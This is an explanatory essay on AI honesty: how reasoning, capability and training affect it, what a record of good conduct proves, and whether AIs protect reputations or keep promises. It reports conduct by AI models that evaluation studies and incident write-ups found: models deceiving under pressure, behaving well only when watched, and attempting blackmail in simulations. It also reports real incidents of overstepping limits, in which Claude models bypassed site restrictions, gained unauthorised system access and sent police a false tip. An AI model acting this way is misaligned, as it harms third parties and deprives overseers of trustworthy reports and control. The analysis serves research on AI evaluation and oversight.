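Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can sometimes switch this off. This lets researchers vary how much a model reasons without changing its training, which avoids many of the problems of comparing different models.

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun et al., 2026) found that reasoning made models more honest. The models were given dilemmas in which honesty had a downside. In one, a manager praises an employee for a colleague's analysis, and the employee would lose a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000 by correcting the mistake. The models favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they had to answer at once, and more often when they reasoned first. Longer reasoning generally increased honesty further, though its length made little difference for Gemini 3 Flash.

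The models do not seem to have become honest by finding better arguments. When Yuan and colleagues removed the conclusions from one model's reasoning and asked another model to predict them, the second model identified 97% of the honest recommendations but only 53% of the deceptive ones, which is close to chance. Rewording the dilemma, running the model again or adding random noise to its internal calculations also turned many deceptive answers into honest ones, and much more rarely did the reverse. Yuan and colleagues propose that honesty is a more stable state for these models, so extra processing of almost any kind tends to move them towards it. This would be quite different from Singer's escalator, where each step follows from the one before.

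*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) found that reasoning reduced cooperation. The main test was a four-player public goods game. If a player contributes 100 points, the game doubles them and divides the 200 equally, so the contributor gets back 50. Each player does better by keeping the points, but if all four contribute, each ends up with 200.

| Model family | Contributed without reasoning | Contributed with reasoning |
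|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 96% | 20% |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking) | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 23% | 0% |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 99% | 93% |

GPT-4o and o1 differ in more than how much they reason, so Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason step by step. When it reasoned in 15 steps, its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33%. GPT-4o had generated the steps itself, and the last step in one example was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", so the reasoning may have included an aim that the original question didn't specify.

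Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o models earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 models earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 took advantage of GPT-4o's contributions and earned more. High-scoring students at Warwick learned to cooperate in a repeated game, while cooperation in the o1 groups stayed at about 20%. But the students knew how likely another round was and played many games, whereas Li and Shirado told the models only that future interactions were uncertain.

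The evidence on lying under pressure is mixed. Shanghai AI Lab highlights Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 69% for honesty with reasoning and 74% without. The lab suggests that reasoning may sometimes enable more sophisticated deception. In the same results, however, Qwen-3-32b was more honest with reasoning (52% against 45%), and Qwen-3-8b scored about the same either way (51% and 52%). The average change across the three models is close to zero.

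Much of the apparent conflict arises because the tasks measure different things. A player who keeps points in a public goods game has told no lie and broken no agreement, so a model could become both more honest and less generous when it reasons. Yuan and colleagues measured which option a model recommended, which they note doesn't capture what it would do under stress. MASK comes closer to measuring conduct, because the model itself makes the false statement.

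Reasoning may also help a model work out what a task seems to call for. That could be the decent answer in a moral dilemma, the highest score in a game, or the employer's message in a press office. This guess would fit all three sets of results, but it is hard to reconcile with how poorly the written reasoning predicted deceptive recommendations. A better test would give the same models all three kinds of task, with reasoning on and off.

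Research on people doesn't provide a simple comparison either. Yuan and colleagues cite experiments in which time pressure made people more honest, but in the combined experiments on intuition described earlier, people lied more when the only victim was abstract.

### Separating capability from training

Models with similar capability can differ widely in honesty. In Shanghai AI Lab's tests, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had nearly the same accuracy (85% and 84%) but honesty scores of 94% and 49%. Xu and colleagues found that in long tasks, when given an inducement, GLM 5.3-Flash deceived 94% of the time and GPT 5.6-Sol 48%, although the two had similar benchmark scores.

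Hu and colleagues changed models' honesty experimentally by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on correct answers to mathematical problems and another on wrong ones. On the part of MASK in which the model has to state facts, the copy trained on correct answers scored 57% for honesty and the other scored 34%. Training on bad medical advice had a similar effect, although neither set of examples was about lying under pressure. However, the model trained on wrong mathematics did not become less honest in the part of MASK about disinformation.

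Even a small amount of bad training data could make a model less honest. When Hu and colleagues mixed bad medical advice into ordinary training examples at a rate of 1%, Qwen 2.5 7B's honesty score was a quarter lower than the original model's, and Llama's fell by 8%. At rates of 5% to 20%, both models did about as well as before on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Honesty can therefore change a good deal while capability stays almost the same, as the possibility version of the orthogonality thesis would lead us to expect.

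This makes correlations across models hard to interpret, because companies also change how they train models to behave as they make them more capable. Suppose each step up in capability lowers a model's honesty score by 5 points, and each unit of honesty training raises it by 10. One company adds a unit of honesty training with every new model, and another never adds any.

| | First model | Second model | Third model |
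|---|---|---|---|
| Company that adds honesty training | 55 | 60 | 65 |
| Company that does not | 55 | 50 | 45 |

In this example, capability makes models less honest, but someone who studied only the first company would conclude the opposite, and someone who averaged the two companies would find no relationship. Including more models doesn't solve the problem if they come from the same few developers. Ren and colleagues compared 27 models from five families, and they attribute high honesty scores to design and fine-tuning as well as capability.

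A correlation between capability and honesty across models can help a customer choose between existing systems. It can also refute the claim that capability reliably brings honesty. But a developer can't use it to predict how honest the next model would be if it were more capable and its honesty training stayed the same.

Comparing models of different sizes from the same generation of one family comes closer to answering that, because the developer probably trained them in similar ways. Shanghai AI Lab tested two families at three sizes each, measured in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

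| Family and sizes | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8, 70 and 405 billion) | 56% | 56% | 71% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7, 32 and 72 billion) | 60% | 52% | 48% |

Larger Llama 3.1 models were more honest than smaller ones, but larger Qwen 2.5 models were less honest. The lab tested only two sizes of Qwen 3. The larger model was about as honest as the smaller one with reasoning on and less honest with it off. If capability itself had a strong effect, honesty should have changed in the same direction with size in every family, unless the developers trained their larger models differently from their smaller ones.

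The training that makes a model more capable can also change what its honesty depends on. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares versions of a model from early and late in reinforcement learning, in which a grader rewards good outputs. The researchers led some copies to believe that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leaders demanded honesty, and led others to believe the reverse. In a coding task that tempted the model to break a promise, the early version behaved much the same with either belief. The late version broke its promise 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and far more often when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task.

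## When a capable AI system's good conduct is a reason to trust it

### What people infer from intelligence

Many people treat an AI system's intelligence as a reason to trust it. *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine preregistered studies on this with 3,895 participants, most of them British. Participants read about an AI, or in some studies a man called Tom, and rated how moral, trustworthy and dangerous they expected the AI or Tom to be.

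In one study, 695 people read that experts had rated an agent either extremely high or very low on a single trait. People expected the agent to be more moral when it was described as highly intelligent than when its intelligence was rated very low. Described intelligence accounted for 11% of the variation in expected morality, after setting aside the effects of other factors. The reverse inference was slightly stronger, with described morality accounting for 15% of the variation in expected intelligence.

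People who know only that Tom is clever may assume he is good at everything. Myers and Everett therefore used a second design, in which participants rated an agent of low intelligence, read that a breakthrough had made it superhumanly intelligent, and rated it again. The breakthrough was a pill for Tom and an advance in machine learning for the AI. Although only intelligence had changed, participants also expected the agent to be more moral, and the increase was larger for the AI than for Tom.

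"Moral" can mean knowing what is right or caring about it, and a more intelligent AI probably knows more about what is right. So Myers and Everett asked separately about moral competence (understanding norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, explaining judgements) and moral motivation (wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair). They also told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve whatever goals the agent had. Described intelligence accounted for 50% of the variation in expected competence and 16% in expected motivation. Participants expected an agent that was better at achieving its goals to have better goals, an inference that defenders of the orthogonality thesis reject.

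In the last study, 365 people used a slider to estimate how a jump in intelligence would change each quality. The table gives the average expected increase, divided by the standard deviation of the answers.

| Quality | AI | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Moral motivation | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Danger | 0.46 | 0.20 |

Participants expected a more intelligent AI to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous, although the result for danger varied considerably across the nine studies. Those who expected a bigger improvement in the AI's motives also expected a bigger increase in trustworthiness. When Myers and Everett controlled for the expected improvement in motives, expecting more competence was associated with slightly less trust.

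These answers concern imaginary agents, and people may act differently when they have something to lose. For example, students in the earlier experiment cooperated less when they could see each other's test scores. Myers and Everett also accept that the inference may be roughly right at present, because more capable models tend to agree more with human moral intuitions. They attribute this to safety training and worry that people who credit intelligence instead will see less need for that training. But agreement with human intuitions is evidence about a model's judgement. The evidence on conduct is less favourable, since more capable models were not reliably more honest in benchmark tests.

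### What a good record proves

A record of good conduct is better evidence than intelligence, but its value depends on whether the AI thought anyone was watching. Suppose a customer thinks there is an 80% chance that an AI is well-meaning and a 20% chance that it is calculating, behaving well only when that serves its aims. Both kinds behave well whenever they think they are being watched. After a thousand honest transactions that the AI knew were being watched, the customer's estimate should still be 80%, because a calculating AI would have produced the same record.

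Now suppose the customer learns of five cases in which the AI believed that nobody could see it. A well-meaning AI would behave well in all of them. A calculating AI would behave well in half of such cases, perhaps because the other half offer more worth taking. The chance that it would behave well in all five is (½)<sup>5</sup>, or 1/32. If the record is clean, Bayes' rule gives the customer a new estimate of

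0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 1/32) = 0.99.

The odds that the AI is well-meaning start at 4 to 1 and double with each unobserved case, reaching 128 to 1 after five.

This calculation requires the AI to believe that it is unobserved, but recent models often suspect that they are being tested, as Nolan (2025) reported of a new Claude model in *‘I think you’re testing me’*. If a calculating AI suspects a test in 90% of cases, and behaves well in all of those and half of the rest, it will behave well in 95% of cases overall. Each clean result is therefore only weak evidence that an AI is not calculating. Repeated clean results add even less if its suspicions are not independent. For example, there might be a 90% chance that it can recognise every test of a certain kind and a 10% chance that it recognises none of them.

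| What a calculating AI believes | Estimate after 5 clean cases | Estimate after 68 clean cases |
|---|---|---|
| It is always watched | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| It is never watched | 0.99 | above 0.999 |
| It suspects 90% of cases, independently | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 90% chance that it recognises them all | 0.82 | 0.82 |

In the last row, more tests of the same kind would never raise the estimate above 0.82. A few tests of different kinds would be more informative than thousands of similar ones.

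Good conduct under small temptations is also weak evidence of good conduct under large ones. Suppose the customer allows for a third kind of AI, which has something like the limited guilt described earlier and cheats only when the gain is big enough. The customer starts with a 60% chance that the AI would never cheat, a 20% chance that it has limited guilt and a 20% chance that it is calculating. Five clean cases with small temptations, all unobserved, reduce the chance that it is calculating to below 1%. But they raise the chance that it would never cheat only to 74%, because an AI with limited guilt would have passed all five too. The customer can rely on this AI with small sums but still has good reason to keep it away from large ones.

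### Whether an AI has a reputation to lose

An AI's concern for its reputation might keep it honest even if a customer can't be sure of its motives. Whether it does depends on the terms of the honesty condition (the gain from cheating, the value of a good name, the agent's patience and the chance of detection), and each of these is different for an AI.

The gain from cheating is hard to estimate, because most AI models earn nothing for themselves. It depends on what a model's training has led it to pursue, which may be finishing a task or getting a high score. The gain is clearer when AI agents handle money. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that customers trust with more business as its ratings improve and its record lengthens. The agent earns a fee on that business but could steal part of it, so a better reputation gives it both more to lose and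 more to steal. Suppose it handles 1,000 in each period, charges 5% and could steal half. Stealing would get it 500 now instead of 50, a difference of 450, which would grow to 900 if its business doubled.

The value of a good name depends on whether the agent has to keep the same name. Gatta and colleagues focus mainly on agents whose owners nobody can identify, such as those that trade on some blockchain systems. Such an agent can cheat and then return under a new name. The grain trader whose name was worth 20 a period, with a discount factor of 0.9, stood to lose 180 by getting caught. If the trader could return under another name and win back full trust after five periods, the loss would be only about 74. Cheating for a gain of 100 would then pay even if detection were certain. The same owner could also run several agents at once and have them rate one another highly.

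Gatta and colleagues consider requiring the agent to put down a deposit that it forfeits if it cheats. In the example above, ignoring the cost of tying up the money, a deposit of 45% of the business it handles would remove the immediate gain from stealing. But that cost also makes honest work less profitable. The model also assumes an agent that wants to make as much money as possible over time, which may describe an AI's owner better than the AI.

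A well-known model has almost the opposite problem, because many copies of it share one name. Suppose that name is worth 1,000,000 to all the copies together, a copy can gain 100 by cheating, and the chance of detection is one in a thousand. A copy that cares about the whole group will be honest if it is the only one tempted, because cheating carries an expected loss of 1,000. But copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation. If 20,000 of them cheat at once, they gain 2,000,000 in total and lose at most the 1,000,000 their name is worth. A copy that cares only about its own task has even less reason for restraint, because that task will soon be over. Observers can, however, learn about all the copies by testing one, whereas customers learn little about one trader from another's honesty.

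How far ahead an AI looks is also uncertain. Developers may replace a model within months, so one that expects to be retired whatever it does has little future to protect by behaving well, unless it cares about its successors. Customers can't rely on a model's name either, because a new version may keep the name but not the old version's dispositions. An AI that wants to keep running, or to keep its present goals, has a reason for restraint, but only while people can retrain it or shut it down.

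Detection looks like the most favourable part of the condition, because developers can record everything a model writes and does, but reading it all is difficult. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security exercises. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but that search missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, so the chance of catching one copy of Claude depended partly on the skill and honesty of other copies. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

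In practice, the developer holds much of a model's reputation. When a Claude model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in 2026, police officials met Anthropic representatives, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026). A large developer fits the honesty condition much better than its models do, because it has a lasting identity, revenue that depends on trust, and long-term plans. It therefore has a strong reason to train its models to behave well where customers will notice, but a weaker reason to look for misconduct that no outsider would find.

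### Whether an AI would keep its promises

An AI with no reputation to protect might still offer a promise. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the extreme case of a young AI that cares nothing for human preferences but that people can still shut down, in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay on their book's website. People could let the AI grow into a superintelligence if it agreed to spend a significant share of the universe's resources on a future that people would consider wonderful. Yudkowsky and Soares think people should not make this deal, because the AI would not keep it.

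Yudkowsky and Soares first argue that keeping promises is useful to humans mainly because it makes other people want to deal with them again. Natural selection could not easily produce genes that made people keep only the promises that affected their reputations. A general distaste for lying and cheating was easier to evolve, so people sometimes keep promises that bring them nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that gradient descent, the process that adjusts a model's parameters during training, will happen to produce the same distaste. They add that humans often stop honouring agreements when one side becomes much stronger, as when European colonists broke treaties with Native American tribes that could no longer resist.

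Yudkowsky and Soares's second argument is that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep its word, since nobody could punish it. The young AI might make a sincere commitment, but people could not tell it from a false one. They compare this to buying a used car from a salesman who offers working cars only to customers who can tell the difference. Two superintelligent AIs might be better able to judge each other's commitments. Their institute, MIRI, designed a program called FairBot, which cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two FairBots will cooperate even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, even if their code is completely different. People cannot check an AI's intentions in this way. In terms of Gauthier's model, an AI that means to cheat can pass as honest just as often as an honest one, so being honest earns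 an AI no extra trust.

The best reply to the first argument is that language models learn from an enormous amount of writing in which people make promises, keep them and condemn those who don't, so gradient descent doesn't have to find human honour by accident. The evolutionary explanation may even count in the models' favour. If a general habit of keeping one's word was easier for evolution to produce than a policy of keeping it only when that pays, it may be easier for training to produce too. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially after training to talk like honourable people, but they expect the habit to break down in a superintelligence. They would treat the superintelligence as a different person from the AI that made the promise, and they point out that most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at the age of four.

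Experience with Claude suggests that training on human writing can make a model's behaviour better or worse. In simulated companies in 2025, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail or other misconduct in up to 96% of the scenarios tested, according to The Jerusalem Post. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traced this behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. Anthropic's researchers improved the behaviour by training models on documents about Claude's principles and on stories of AIs behaving admirably, as described in Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Haiku 4.5 Achieves Perfect Alignment Evaluation Score*. So developers can give a model something like human scruples, at least as far as such tests can measure. But those scruples might not survive a large increase in capability. One reason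 for doubt is the experiment in which later training made a model's promise-keeping depend on what it predicted a grader would reward.

One reply to the second argument is that people and the AI would deal with each other repeatedly. People might hand over power gradually, so that the AI never reached an obvious last round. It might also want other AIs to trust it, and they could notice how it treated people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that one side can sometimes see that the game is over. The colonists who broke treaties cared too little about their reputations to be deterred. Their answer seems right for an AI that no longer needs anything from people, but it gives no reason to expect that an AI that still depends on people would break its word.

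How much an AI must give up to keep a promise also matters. An AI with even a slight preference for keeping its word would keep a promise that required it to give up almost nothing, but the bargain Yudkowsky and Soares describe would require it to give up a great deal. They believe a superintelligence would not give up even a small amount, which follows only if it has no preference for keeping its word, or a badly distorted one. They expect training to distort its preferences, and compare the result to humans' taste for ice cream, which comes from tastes that helped our ancestors reproduce but now lead people to foods that don't. This fear is reasonable, but it is a prediction about training, and the evidence so far comes from much weaker systems.

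### Unintended actions on real websites

Most tests of an AI's honesty use moral choices that somebody designed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers cases where such choices arose on real websites, some run by American government agencies. Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

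The false tip was one of these cases. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form. According to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), it wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", but left the name and contact fields blank. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

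The police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026), more than 11 weeks later. Without the developer's records, they would probably never have learned where the tip came from. Haiku 4.5 was also the model with the perfect alignment score. Good results in tests about blackmail evidently did not ensure that it would recognise that it should avoid making a false statement to the police.

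Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. Neither kind of AI in the calculation about good records behaves like this, because a well-meaning AI would not invent a witness to a murder and a calculating one would see nothing to gain by it. Haiku 4.5 seems to have carried out its task with too little regard for anyone outside the task.

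The more serious incidents found in the transcript search fit the same description. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to real systems. Anthropic reports that the models kept trying to solve their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to conceal what they had done. This is evidence, though not decisive, that they weren't calculating how to avoid detection, because a transcript search is most likely to find misconduct that nobody has tried to hide. The models' belief that they were in a simulation doesn't fully excuse them either. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions.

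How often such incidents happen depends heavily on opportunity. Four serious incidents in 481 million transcripts is fewer than one in 100 million, but in most of those transcripts the model had little chance to do anything similar. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 had a hacking exercise to complete and internet access, and ran without its usual safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. A customer would learn more from those 43 runs than from all the uneventful transcripts about how Claude will behave when a restriction keeps it from finishing a task.

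Anthropic responded to the October cases by changing its training. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Cutting access removes the opportunity for similar behaviour but doesn't change what the model would do if it had access.

An AI that is merely too persistent is in one way easier to assess than a calculating one. If it isn't adjusting its behaviour for an audience, its good conduct under observation is evidence about its conduct elsewhere, provided the observer has seen it blocked from finishing a task. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of runs. A model with that rate would have almost no chance of completing 43 runs without an incident, so 43 clean runs from its successor would be strong evidence of improvement. They would be much weaker evidence that the problem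 had gone, because a model that misbehaved in 5% of runs would still complete 43 clean runs about 11% of the time.
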